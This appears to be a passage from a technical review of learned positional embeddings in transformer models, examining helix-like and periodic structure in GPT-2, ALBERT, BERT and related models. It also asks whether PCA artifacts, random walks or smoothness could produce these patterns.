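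As in binary counting, slow waves indicate the rough position and fast waves refine it, but the details differ. The last binary digit alternates at every position, the one before it at every second position, and so on, so the frequencies halve from 256 down to 1. In ALBERT base v2, successive frequencies grow by factors of 5, 3 and about 3.3 rather than 2, and the fastest wave has a period of about ten tokens, compared with two for the last binary digit. The components also come in pairs, so ten components amount to about five frequencies.

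There is little reason for the number of components to match the number of binary digits. An angle varies continuously, unlike a binary digit, so a single circle with 512 distinct points would already give every position its own vector. More circles make the positions easier to tell apart when the readings are imprecise. BERT and ALBERT xxlarge are also evidence against the match, since they too have 512 positions but ten components hold only 53 to 72% of their variance. In the smaller ALBERT models, the closeness of ten components to nine digits looks like a coincidence.

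### The first and last positions in ALBERT

In ALBERT base v2, two points lie off the circle, those for positions 0 and 511. Wennberg and Henter attribute this to the marker tokens in these models' inputs. Every input begins with a token called CLS and ends with one called SEP, so position 0 always holds CLS, and position 511 holds SEP whenever the input is long enough to reach it.

The network receives only the sum of a token vector and a position vector. For the first position that sum is always

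x_0 = t_CLS + p_0

Adding any vector to p_0 and subtracting it from t_CLS leaves x_0 unchanged. Since CLS occurs only at position 0, the inputs at other positions don't change either. The prediction task therefore constrains the sum of p_0 and t_CLS but barely constrains how it is split between them, so p_0 need not lie on the circle.

The argument is weaker for position 511. SEP also separates two passages within an input and closes inputs shorter than 512 tokens, so its vector is used at many positions, and training cannot shift it freely to compensate for a change in p_511. Still, p_511 is less constrained than its neighbours because it is never combined with an ordinary word.

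GPT-2's table also has outliers at both ends, but GPT-2 has no CLS or SEP tokens, so its outliers need another explanation, such as the attention sink at position 0 and the missing target at position 1,023. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* leaves open whether a special first token explains the unusual row 0 in that small model, and also notes that position 0 has no earlier position to attend to.

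### Where the word "helix" fits

Three components hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small, but only 27 to 50% in the ALBERT models and 23 to 28% in BERT. "Helix" is a fair description of GPT-2 small but misleading for the other two families, because a three-dimensional plot of them would leave out at least half of the variance. ALBERT base v2 would not look like a corkscrew in such a plot. Its first two components make a single slow turn, so if the third contained the 5-turn wave, the points would form a ring that rises and falls five times.

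The first three components hold 90% of the variance, which also limits the shape of GPT-2 small's curve. The remaining components share the other 10%, so the fourth can hold at most that much. If the advance along the axis came from a slow wave with full turns, the wave's two directions would have equal shares of variance. The third component could then hold no more than 10% either, and the first two would have to hold at least 80%. Otherwise, the advance comes from part of a turn or from a steady drift, which puts most of its variance in one direction. In either case, one rotation and one slow advance dominate, and any further waves are weak.

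Weak waves may still matter. In ALBERT, the fast waves separate neighbouring positions, whatever their share of the variance, and a wave with a few percent of the variance could do the same in GPT-2.

The published descriptions of GPT-2's curve do not say how many turns it makes. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports only that the coils in Stanford's versions have more loops than those in OpenAI's, and Ning and colleagues give no counts. The periods and angles of ALBERT base v2 cannot be assumed to match GPT-2's, because the frequencies differ even among ALBERT models.

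The frequencies would be easy to measure because the weights are public. One could remove rows 0 and 1,023, run PCA on the rest, and fit a sine and a cosine to each leading component, allowing non-integer frequencies. The fit would show how much of the climb is a steady drift and how much is part of a slow turn. It would also show whether any peak at three times the main frequency is stronger than a triangle wave would produce.

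## Similarity between positions depends mostly on their distance

If a position table consists of rotation pairs, the inner product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between the positions. Positions 10 and 15 are then exactly as similar as positions 700 and 705. This property is called translation invariance. In the Gram matrix, entries for pairs the same distance apart lie on the same diagonal, so each diagonal holds a single repeated value and the matrix is Toeplitz.

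### From rotation pairs to distance

Take one rotation pair with radius a and a turn of ω per position. In its plane, position i is the point (a cos ωi, a sin ωi) and position j is the point (a cos ωj, a sin ωj). Their inner product is

a² (cos ωi cos ωj + sin ωi sin ωj) = a² cos(ω(i − j))

by the addition formula for the cosine. Different pairs lie in perpendicular planes, so their contributions simply add up. For a sum of rotations around a centre m, the result is

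p_i · p_j = |m|² + Σ_k a_k² cos(ω_k (i − j))

This assumes that m is perpendicular to all the planes. If it isn't, extra terms appear that depend on i alone or on j alone, and subtracting m from every row removes them.

All the cosines equal 1 at distance zero. With many frequencies, they soon move out of phase as distance grows and largely cancel, leaving one bright band along the main diagonal of the Gram matrix. With only a few, they realign at certain longer distances, which produces more bands parallel to the first. Both patterns are Toeplitz, meaning that the values are constant along each diagonal.

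A steady drift breaks the rule. Suppose one direction rises by c per position and crosses zero in the middle of the table. For two positions a distance d apart, whose midpoint lies z positions from the middle, the drift adds

c² (z − d/2)(z + d/2) = c² (z² − d²/4)

Because of the z² term, pairs near either end have larger inner products than equally spaced pairs in the middle. A strict helix is therefore not translation-invariant by this measure, but a coil that climbs along a slow rotation pair is. (The straight-line distance between two points on a strict helix does depend only on d, since the drift adds c²d² to its square everywhere.)

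### From distance back to rotation pairs

The converse is easiest to prove for positions on a ring, where the last position is next to the first. Suppose the inner product of two positions is some function g of the number of steps between them. Each row of the Gram matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying it by a cosine wave that makes k full turns gives

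Σ_j g(i − j) cos(ω_k j) = λ_k cos(ω_k i), where λ_k = Σ_r g(r) cos(ω_k r)

The same wave comes out, scaled by λ_k, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix. The sine wave with k turns is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. A Gram matrix determines its vectors up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so every table of this kind is a sum of rotation pairs with a_k² = 2λ_k/n, except that the constant and, when n is even, the fastest wave each take up only one direction.

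The eigenvalues λ_k are the Fourier transform of g, so specifying how similarity changes with distance is the same as specifying the weight of each frequency. The proof does not limit the number of frequencies, so translation invariance explains the waves but not why only a few of them are strong.

Positions 0 and 1,023 are the farthest apart in GPT-2, whereas on a ring they would be neighbours. The Gram matrix may therefore be Toeplitz but should not be circulant, and its eigenvectors are not exact Fourier waves. *On the Asymptotic Equivalence* (2016) builds on the fact that the squared difference per row between a Toeplitz matrix and a suitable circulant one shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow, but only if their eigenvalues stay bounded. The eigenvalues of a rotation pair are about na²/2, which grows with the table, so the result suits similarities that fade over a short distance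 better than waves that span the whole table.

Constantin Carathéodory proved that a Toeplitz Gram matrix of any size is exactly a sum of cosines of the distance, provided that the waves may make a fractional number of turns. Rotation pairs therefore still exist when the positions lie on a line instead of a ring. However, PCA may return mixtures of these pairs, especially of the slow ones.

### Similarity maps and probes for three models

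*What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) maps the cosine similarity of every pair of positions in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. The maps of GPT-2 and the fixed 2017 table both have a clear periodic pattern. In BERT's map, nearby positions are similar, but there is no recognizable pattern at longer distances, and the map breaks abruptly at position 128. RoBERTa's map looks much like BERT's, but it lacks the break and has some extra structure close to the diagonal.

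The break coincides with the switch in BERT's training from sequences of 128 tokens to sequences of 512. To find out how else the two models differ, Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batches. Its map resembled BERT's but had no break, so they suggested that large batches produce clearer position information.

They also tested what two simple probes could recover from the vectors. One used linear regression to predict a position from its vector, and was tested only on rows left out of the fitting. The other used logistic regression to predict which of two positions comes later. For a fair comparison, both probes used only the first 512 rows of GPT-2's table.

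| Position table | Average error in position | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed formula | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen's conclusion that BERT's table contains almost nothing about absolute position seems too strong. Always guessing the middle of the table would give an average error of 128, and guessing the order at random would be wrong half the time. BERT does much better than either. Its 384 less-trained rows probably account for part of the remaining error. The fixed table's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its slowest waves are nearly straight over 512 positions, so linear regression can recover position from them directly.

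Wang and Chen's second probe was meant to test relative position, but it tests only the order of two positions. They had first tried to predict distance with linear regression and found it too hard. Rotation pairs would explain the failure, because they encode the distance between two positions in products of their embedding entries, and linear regression can only add weighted entries. Predicting order is easier because it only requires comparing two absolute positions.

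Wang and Chen attribute the contrast between the models to their training tasks. BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so nearby words may be enough to predict them. GPT-2 uses only the preceding text and may need more precise positions. ALBERT is a problem for this explanation because it also fills in hidden words, yet its position embeddings form smooth, periodic waves.

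### How close the Gram matrix is to Toeplitz

In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021), Wennberg and Henter measured the pattern instead of judging it by eye. They find the Toeplitz matrix closest to the Gram matrix, which one gets by replacing every entry with the average of its diagonal, and calculate

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

RSS is the sum of squared differences between the two matrices, and TSS is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the Gram matrix and their mean. An R² of 1 means distance explains all the variation in the entries. The toy helix with eight positions has an R² of 0.98 because its rise is small compared with its circle.

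A fairly high R² does not prove rotation, though. If the rows of a long table were evenly spaced on a straight line centred on zero, the score would be 0.73. Even random noise would score above zero, because a random vector has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other vector. This gives a bright main diagonal on a dark background, which is a Toeplitz pattern. The score for noise would be about 0.2 in a table of ALBERT's size and about 0.6 in one of BERT base's size. Scores are therefore comparable only between tables of the same size, and the maps are still needed to see what kind of pattern produced a score.

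ALBERT's position embedding tables are all the same size. Wennberg and Henter found that R² was higher in version 2 of the ALBERT models, which was trained for longer, than in version 1. The average score on five language benchmarks, which cover sentiment, inference and reading comprehension, tended to rise with R².

This correlation is based on very few models. The ALBERT family has four sizes in two versions, and these eight models are related, so they are not independent observations. Longer training could also improve the benchmark scores and smooth the position table without either causing the other.

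*On Position Embeddings in BERT* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2021) compares 12 BERT variants with different position encodings. For each variant, the paper calculates the share of variance in first-layer attention weights that distance does not explain (1 − R²). With the special tokens CLS and SEP left out, this share had a correlation of −0.61 with the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. On two versions of SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, the correlations were −0.51 and −0.58. Models in which distance explained less of the variance tended to do worse. But with 12 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.58 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is borderline. With the special tokens included, the correlation for GLUE was positive, at 0.42.

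An intervention would be more convincing than a correlation, and Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek came closer to one in *The Locality and Symmetry of Positional Encodings* (2023). They pre-trained a version of BERT whose position scores initially depended only on distance but could change during training. This version averaged 81.7 over ten tasks, compared with 77.8 for ordinary BERT. However, its scores also favoured nearby words from the start and differed between attention heads, so the gain may have little to do with translation invariance.

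Wennberg and Henter map more models than Wang and Chen do. All their maps show some Toeplitz structure, but it is much stronger in RoBERTa and in ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, than in BERT itself. In most BERT models, the pattern is clear only among the first 128 positions. In the two cased models, which distinguish capital letters, the last 128 rows form a uniform patch, and Wennberg and Henter suspect that training barely changed them.

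### From the table to the attention scores

The attention scores contain p_i M p_jᵀ and not the plain inner product. Within the plane of one rotation pair, M acts as a two-by-two matrix, and the result is a mixture of four terms:

cos(ω(i − j)), sin(ω(i − j)), cos(ω(i + j)), sin(ω(i + j))

The first two terms depend only on distance and direction. The last two depend on the pair's absolute position in the text, as do any terms in which M combines two different frequencies. A table with a perfectly Toeplitz Gram matrix can therefore still produce attention scores that are not translation-invariant. Training would have to keep the position-dependent terms small, because the architecture does not. *Spectral Lens* (2026) proves that absolute position tables break translation invariance for almost any choice of numbers. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025), which builds a theory of attention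 on Toeplitz matrices, has to assume it.

Wennberg and Henter calculated the attention scores for all 12 heads in the first layer of ALBERT base v2, replacing every token vector with the average over the vocabulary so that only position could make the scores differ. The resulting matrices are also close to Toeplitz. Some heads' scores peak at short distances, such as at the previous or next token, while other heads hardly respond to position.

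"The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models" proposes replacing or supplementing position vectors with a trained function of the distance between tokens. The function is a sum of a few bell-shaped curves, and its value is added directly to each head's attention scores. Adding it to ALBERT base v2 gave small gains on most of eight GLUE tasks. Using it alone worked less well than using ordinary position vectors, perhaps because the model had been pre-trained with those vectors.

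*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) runs a similar test on GPT-2 small, calculating p_i M p_jᵀ for the heads in all 12 layers with the divisor in LayerNorm fixed at its average over about 400,000 tokens. Many heads give nearly constant values, so they are trivially translation-invariant. Others give high values at short distances and again at distances of around 300. The peak at short distances is the same throughout the table, but the one near 300 is regular only in the middle and changes towards the ends.

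A second peak at 300 would fit a rotation pair with a period of about 300 tokens, or between three and four turns over GPT-2's 1,024 positions. The peak would only roughly indicate the helix's frequency, since M can strengthen some waves and weaken others.

The least regular head is in the first layer. To see how much its irregularity matters, the same study applied the softmax to its scores in windows of 128 positions starting at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400. The head concentrated on recent positions, over about the same range in every window, except very close to the start of the text. The attention weights vary much less with absolute position than the scores do.

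In experiments for *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), GPT-2's most likely next token also stayed the same when all the positions shifted by a moderate amount, though the effect was weaker than in models with rotary encodings.

### The fixed table is Toeplitz too

The fixed 2017 table consists entirely of sine-cosine pairs, so its Gram matrix is exactly Toeplitz, as Wang and colleagues also point out. The Gram matrices of trained tables are only approximately Toeplitz, so training does not discover a property that the formula lacks. Wennberg and Henter's comparison of position encodings nevertheless lists the fixed table as not translation-invariant. That label makes sense only for attention scores, where M can destroy translation invariance.

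Wang and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They fed BERT the same word repeated many times and averaged the first layer's attention weights over 300 different words. They then calculated the share of variance that distance does not explain, which is zero when translation invariance is perfect.

| Position vectors in BERT | All tokens | Without CLS and SEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.99 |
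| Trained table | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Fixed formula | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Formula with trained frequencies | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Without the special tokens, the trained table gives the most regular attention of the four, even though its Gram matrix is less regular than the fixed table's. When the special tokens are included, it does much worse than the fixed table, because it treats the position of CLS as a special case. The comparison somewhat favours the trained table, because all four models started from a BERT that Google had trained with such a table, and the other three had only seven further passes through the data to adapt.

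Trained and fixed tables differ in how much weight they give each frequency. In the fixed table, every sine-cosine pair has the same radius, whereas in ALBERT base v2 a few frequencies account for nearly all the variance. When Wang and colleagues kept the formula's equal radii but let training adjust the frequencies, most frequencies became lower than in the 2017 formula, which makes distant positions more similar.

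## Whether principal component analysis creates the pattern

Much of the evidence for waves in position tables comes from PCA, but PCA can also produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), a neuroscience paper, named these waves phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, explains that they can arise when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when signals are shifted copies of one another. Neighbouring rows of a trained position table are usually similar, so the table changes smoothly with position. A helix in a PCA plot might therefore reflect only this smoothness.

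### How smoothness turns into waves

When the rows of a table change gradually but follow no other pattern, neighbouring rows are alike and most of the spread is between distant rows. The coordinate along the first component therefore tends to run from one extreme at the start of the table to the other at the end, like half a turn of a cosine. The next coordinate must be uncorrelated with the first and still change slowly, so it tends to be high at both ends and low in the middle, like a full turn. Each further component reverses once more, which adds another half turn.

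Patterns created by PCA have misled researchers before. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) recounts that a 1994 book on human genetics and a 2016 paper on the training of neural networks both reported periodic patterns that later work traced to PCA.

Shifted copies produce waves in a different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case in which every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but the response of neuron i is shifted by a small time τ_i. With a_i for the strength of the response,

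y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Although there is only one signal, PCA finds a second component shaped like the signal's slope z′, which goes up and then down like one cycle of a sine. Konstantin (2012) used larger shifts in a short demonstration. It starts with a step function of 50 random heights and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount so that whatever falls off one end reappears at the other. PCA of these copies gives sine and cosine waves, so even matching sine-cosine pairs do not prove that someone has found a rotation.

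The columns of a position table could be shifted copies of a single bump, each centred on a different position. They would then act as overlapping detectors for different places in the text, but PCA would still return waves.

### The random walk

The random walk is the case with an exact answer. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves through a space of many dimensions by adding an independent random step each time:

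x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Nothing in this process rotates or repeats. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the inner products between the points become predictable. After PCA, the coordinate of step t along component k of a walk with n steps is

√(2λ_k/n) · cos(πkt/n), with λ_k = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n))

Over the whole walk the angle grows from 0 to πk, so component k makes k/2 turns. For small k the eigenvalue λ_k is close to n²/(π²k²). Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, the share of variance in component k is

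ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The formula can be checked directly. Taking second differences (twice each value minus its two neighbours) undoes the multiplication of a cosine by the Gram matrix of the centred walk, and the second difference of a cosine is the same cosine times 2 − 2 cos(πk/n). One intermediate formula in the paper divides by the spread around the starting point, which is three times the spread around the average, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then rescale the shares to add up to 1, which gives the right result.

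| Component | Turns | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |

The first three components of a random walk hold about 83% of its variance, not far below the 90% in GPT-2 small. GPT-2's share is far above that of pure noise, which shows that its position embeddings are not independent of one another but is weak evidence about the shape they form.

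A slightly smoother walk can match GPT-2's share of variance in the first three components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also give the eigenvalues for a walk with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction of the previous one. With 1,024 steps and a fraction of 97.5%, their formula gives a share of 90%. This calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that a table with no oscillation could have the same share as GPT-2's, but it does not show that such a walk produced GPT-2's table.

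The mathematics assumes far more dimensions than steps, whereas GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions and only 768 dimensions. This mismatch makes little difference to the leading components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found close agreement with the theory for 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. With only 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but still recognizable.

The walk looks a little like a helix when its first three components are plotted in three dimensions. The first two components form a parabola, and the second and third form a curve that crosses itself once, so the point advances along the first axis while making one loop around it. These three components never contain more than one and a half turns, so a plot of them with several turns would need another explanation.

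### A Toeplitz Gram matrix is not enough either

A random walk may be a poor model of a position table because it tends to move away from its starting point. The two ends of a long random walk are about twice as far from its average point as the middle is, while GPT-2's vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions.

Adding a pull towards the origin removes this difference. In what Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein call a discrete Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each step first shrinks the current vector by a fraction α and then adds noise:

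x_t = (1 − α) x_{t−1} + ξ_t

In many dimensions, the point moves away from the origin until the pull balances the noise, and then it wanders over a sphere of nearly constant radius. There, the inner product of positions i and j is proportional to (1 − α)^|i−j|. Because this depends only on the distance between i and j, the Gram matrix is Toeplitz, but similarity only decreases as that distance grows. With α at 0.0001, the PCA curves of a 1,000-step process were almost identical to those of a free random walk. They became unrecognizable at 0.1, where similarity to earlier positions fades almost completely within a few dozen steps.

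High scores for translation invariance therefore don't rule out phantom oscillations, because a smooth random process can be translation-invariant without favouring any frequency.

### Single columns and similarity curves

Some of the evidence for waves does not depend on PCA. In GPT-2 small, many individual columns of the unrotated position table look like sine or triangle waves. Shifted bumps would make each column rise and fall only once, while smoothed noise would make it rise and fall at irregular intervals and by irregular amounts. The regularity of GPT-2's columns is therefore strong evidence for waves, but it has mostly been judged from plots, so it is a poor basis for estimating exact frequencies.

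Cosine similarity between the raw vectors is another test. In a random walk, it falls steadily with distance. If the vectors are measured from the walk's starting point, the similarity of positions i and j, where i comes first, is about √(i/j), so position 100 has a similarity of 0.71 with position 200 and 0.33 with position 900. Smoothness explains high similarity at short distances, but it doesn't explain why similarity would fall and then rise again.

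GPT-2's similarity does rise again. Yedidia, in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, credits Lukas Finnveden with an early observation of the periodic pattern, and Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found oscillations when they averaged the similarities by distance. Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations are artifacts of training, such as a poor solution that the model settled into. PCA cannot be responsible, because they did not use it to calculate the similarities.

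### Frequencies with gaps

The principal components of a smooth process with no preferred frequency are waves whose frequencies rise in order, with half a turn, one turn, one and a half turns, two turns, and so on. If the positions form a ring, the waves make only whole numbers of turns, with a sine and a cosine for each. Smoothness therefore does not explain strong waves at a few scattered frequencies with little in between.

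ALBERT base v2 passes this test easily, with peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns. A wave of 49 turns would be component 98 in a random walk and hold about 0.006% of the variance, but in ALBERT base v2 it is among the ten leading components. The weaker five of those ten average more than 6% of the variance each.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gaps. If ALBERT's 128 columns were independent smoothed noise, the total power at each frequency would typically vary by only about 9% around a smooth curve. This figure comes from a calculation rather than a published test, and the variation would be larger if the columns were copies of one another. In Konstantin's demonstration, every row is a copy of the same staircase, so the strongest waves are the ones that staircase contains. Even there, the frequencies are present in the data, and PCA only separates them.

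By contrast, a smooth low-frequency curve is weak evidence by itself. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes a model with 48 dimensions reserved for position. Two principal components account for 94.1% of the variance in its position table, and at least 98% of the power of each is in the lowest four bins of a cosine transform. Those bins correspond to a constant and waves of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles, which one would expect from any smooth sequence. The table may well have a simple shape, but the sine-like components do not show that the model learned to use waves.

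The comparison model in the same paper shows that PCA does not always produce slow waves. Its first two components hold only 23.4% of the variance, and less than 0.2% of their power is at low frequencies. PCA produces slow waves when the rows of the embedding table change slowly, which they evidently do not in this model.

### Fourier power without a choice of axes

The gap test uses a Fourier transform, and researchers often apply the transform to the principal components. It is possible to avoid PCA here as well. For each column, square the strength of frequency k, and then add the squares over all columns:

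Σ_columns (A_k² + B_k²) = Σ_i Σ_j cos(2πk(i − j)/n) p_i · p_j

The right-hand side contains only inner products, which do not depend on the axes, so the total power at each frequency is the same in the raw columns as in the full set of principal components. PCA can concentrate the power at one frequency in fewer columns, but it cannot create a peak in the total. For a random walk, the total falls smoothly as frequency rises, even though each component on its own looks like a wave.

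This only works if all the components are included. Leaving out the weaker ones removes power, mostly from frequencies that were already weak, which makes the remaining peaks look cleaner. In ALBERT base v2 the effect is negligible because ten components hold practically all the variance. It would matter in BERT, where ten components leave out between 35% and 47% of it.

Wennberg and Henter's published spectrum of ALBERT base v2 adds magnitudes, √(A_k² + B_k²), instead of their squares, so it depends on the choice of axes. A wave with a magnitude of 1 in a single column contributes 1 to the sum. If the same wave is spread evenly over ten columns, it has a magnitude of 0.32 in each and contributes 3.2, although its power is the same. The relative heights of the peaks are therefore uncertain by up to a factor of about three if ten components enter the sum.

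The four peaks are probably at the right frequencies. Adding magnitudes boosts a frequency scattered over all ten components more than it boosts a strong wave, which PCA gathers into about two. Adding squares instead should therefore make the peaks stand out more. Recomputing the spectrum from the raw table would be a better check than this arithmetic.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) avoids the choice of axes by applying a two-dimensional Fourier transform to the Gram matrix. It finds more low-frequency content in the position-dependent part of a trained model's vectors than in the fixed 2017 table. The trained model's Gram matrix is also smoother and lacks the fixed table's sharp spikes on the diagonal. PCA did not create these differences, but a smooth random process would show them too. Only a peak away from the lowest frequencies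 can distinguish waves from smoothness.

### What survives in each model

The helix's turns in GPT-2 are very likely real, because both the individual columns and the similarity curve oscillate without PCA. The number of turns also supports this. If the helix makes three to four turns, as the attention scores suggest, PCA of a random walk would put them in components six to eight, each with less than 2% of the variance. In GPT-2 they are visible in the first three components.

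The helix's advance along its axis is less certain. In almost any smooth table, the leading component runs from one end to the other, and PCA tends to give it the shape of half a cosine. The first and last positions in GPT-2 may really be far apart in that direction, but the half-cosine shape is not evidence that training produced a slow wave.

For ALBERT base v2, the scattered frequencies are the strongest evidence that principal component analysis does not create the pattern. The wave at one turn would be doubtful evidence on its own, because any smooth sequence on a ring would produce it too. The waves at 5, 15 and 49 turns are hard to explain by smoothness.

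The evidence for waves is weakest in BERT. Its similarity map could come from smoothness alone, and its variance is less concentrated than a random walk's, although that does not prove that BERT has no waves.

### A control with smoothed noise

A simple control would settle most of the remaining questions. Someone could fill a table the size of GPT-2 small's with random numbers, smooth each column along the positions until neighbouring rows are as similar as they are in GPT-2, and run the same PCA and Fourier transform. Repeating this with several hundred tables would show what to expect by chance: how many turns the first three components usually make, how much variance they explain, and how much similarity rises again at long distances.

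The smoothing of the random tables should match only how quickly similarity falls at short distances in GPT-2's table. If it reproduced the whole similarity curve, the random tables would also contain GPT-2's waves, and the comparison would be useless. The random tables should also vary mainly in about 40 columns, as GPT-2's table does. Two random vectors with 40 active entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.16 of zero, compared with 0.04 for 768 entries, so chance oscillations would be larger with 40 columns.

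## How the structure varies across models, sizes and training data

The evidence for waves is strongest in GPT-2 small and ALBERT base v2. Some other models have position tables that trace nearly the same curve as GPT-2 small's. Others have tables that change smoothly with position but show no clear wave, even in models with almost the same architecture.

### Nine versions of GPT-2

In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia plotted the first three principal components for nine models: the four sizes of GPT-2 from OpenAI and five GPT-2 models that Stanford trained from scratch. Eight of the nine plots show a clear helix. The curve for gpt2-xl, the largest of the four OpenAI models with 48 layers, is only slightly helix-like, and Yedidia could not explain why.

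Luo and Love report strong oscillations in GPT-2 at every size, including gpt2-xl, despite its weak helix. They compared position vectors by cosine similarity instead of PCA. Both results can be right, because a plot of three principal components could look tangled if gpt2-xl has two rotation pairs of similar strength. A Fourier transform of the full table would show whether this is the reason.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) released five small and five medium models, each trained with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. Yedidia's five Stanford models are presumably either the small set or the medium set. Their helices are shakier than those of OpenAI's models and have more loops, and three components explain less of the variance. All five share these traits despite their different seeds, so chance differences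 in the initial weights are unlikely to be the cause.

Stanford's training must therefore have differed from OpenAI's in some way. The only difference Yedidia knew of was the text. OpenAI used a private collection of web pages, and Stanford used OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Such a small difference in text seems unlikely to change the number of loops by itself, so the training settings are at least as plausible a cause. Either way, the architecture and the 1,024 rows of the table do not determine the number of loops.

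### OPT and Galactica

Luo and Love's survey, published in June 2025, covers more models than any other. For each position table, they mapped the cosine similarity of all pairs of positions and averaged it by distance. The averages are less reliable at long distances. GPT-2 has 1,023 pairs of neighbouring positions but only 24 pairs 1,000 positions apart, and each of those includes one of the first 24 rows, which deviate from the helix.

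Two of the families, OPT and Galactica, come from Meta. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained on general text, in sizes that match OpenAI's GPT-3. *Galactica* (2022) describes models for scientific text. Both families use learned position tables with 2,048 rows, twice as many as GPT-2 has.

Among the OPT models, only the one with 350 million parameters has a periodic pattern like GPT-2's. In the models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, similarity mainly declines with distance, though Luo and Love mention some oscillation. In Galactica, the models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters are periodic, while the one with 6.7 billion comes closer to a steady decline.

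A steady decline in averaged similarity could mean that the table contains no waves, or that it contains so many that they cancel. For example, twenty rotation pairs of equal strength and unrelated frequencies would give a similarity that starts at 1, drops quickly and then stays mostly within about 0.16 of zero. Averaged similarity therefore shows that a few waves dominate GPT-2's table, but it can't show that waves are absent from the larger OPT and Galactica models. Fourier transforms or PCA plots would distinguish the two cases, but Luo and Love did not publish any.

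OPT-350M is also unusual because its released version applies LayerNorm after the attention block instead of before it (*Quantizable Transformers*, 2023). GPT-2 has strong waves even though it applies LayerNorm before attention, as the other OPT models do. So if the order affects the waves at all, it must do so in combination with something else.

### Peaks at different distances

The peaks and troughs of similarity fall at different distances in different models, so Luo and Love think the waves are unlikely to reflect a regular pattern in the text, such as the typical length of a paragraph. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, which share the same training text, vocabulary and table length. If a peak at 300 tokens came from something that recurs in text every 300 tokens, all four models should have it.

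The mismatch rules out a fixed rhythm in the text, but the text could still influence the waves in other ways. The mismatch also means that the estimate of three to four turns for GPT-2 small, which is based on a peak in its attention scores, can't be applied to the larger sizes.

### Code, neuroscience and shuffled text

CodeParrot models have GPT-2's architecture but were trained on Python code. The 110-million-parameter model has periodic position embeddings, but their pattern differs from GPT-2 small's. The position embeddings of the 1.5-billion-parameter model resemble neither those of the smaller CodeParrot model nor those of gpt2-xl. Luo and Love conclude that the training data shape the pattern.

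That may be true, but this comparison only weakly supports it. The patterns differ between sizes of GPT-2 trained on identical text, and between OpenAI's and Stanford's models, which were trained on very similar text. CodeParrot would probably have had its own pattern even if it had been trained on ordinary English.

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a better-controlled set of 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They used three model sizes, three token orders and three sets of initial weights. Each model was trained on windows of text whose tokens ran forwards, backwards or in a fixed shuffled order. All the models went through the same windows in the same sequence five times, so two models with the same size and initial weights differ only in the order of tokens within each window.

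Luo and Love analysed the position tables at the smallest size, 124 million parameters. Similarity between positions declines weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dips below zero and then returns to zero. Training produced this curve, since randomly initialised tables don't have it, but it doesn't repeat as GPT-2's does. The same architecture can therefore learn position tables with or without strong periodicity.

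Luo and Love describe one curve for all three word orders, which is surprising for shuffled text. In a shuffled window, positions 5 and 6 may hold words that were hundreds of places apart in the original paper. If position vectors became similar only because neighbouring words belong together, their similarity should follow the original order, not the shuffled one.

The causal mask could explain this, since it gives neighbouring positions almost the same number of earlier tokens to draw on, whatever the word order. Luo and colleagues found that attention in the shuffled models generally weakened with distance in most layers, which fits this explanation. The description of the similarity curves is brief, though, and gives no separate figures for the shuffled model.

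Position embeddings behave differently in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, usually without a causal mask. Without a mask, the data are the only source of information about order. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) reports on a vision transformer trained on a permuted version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The inner products of its position vectors showed which patches belonged together.

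### A second language

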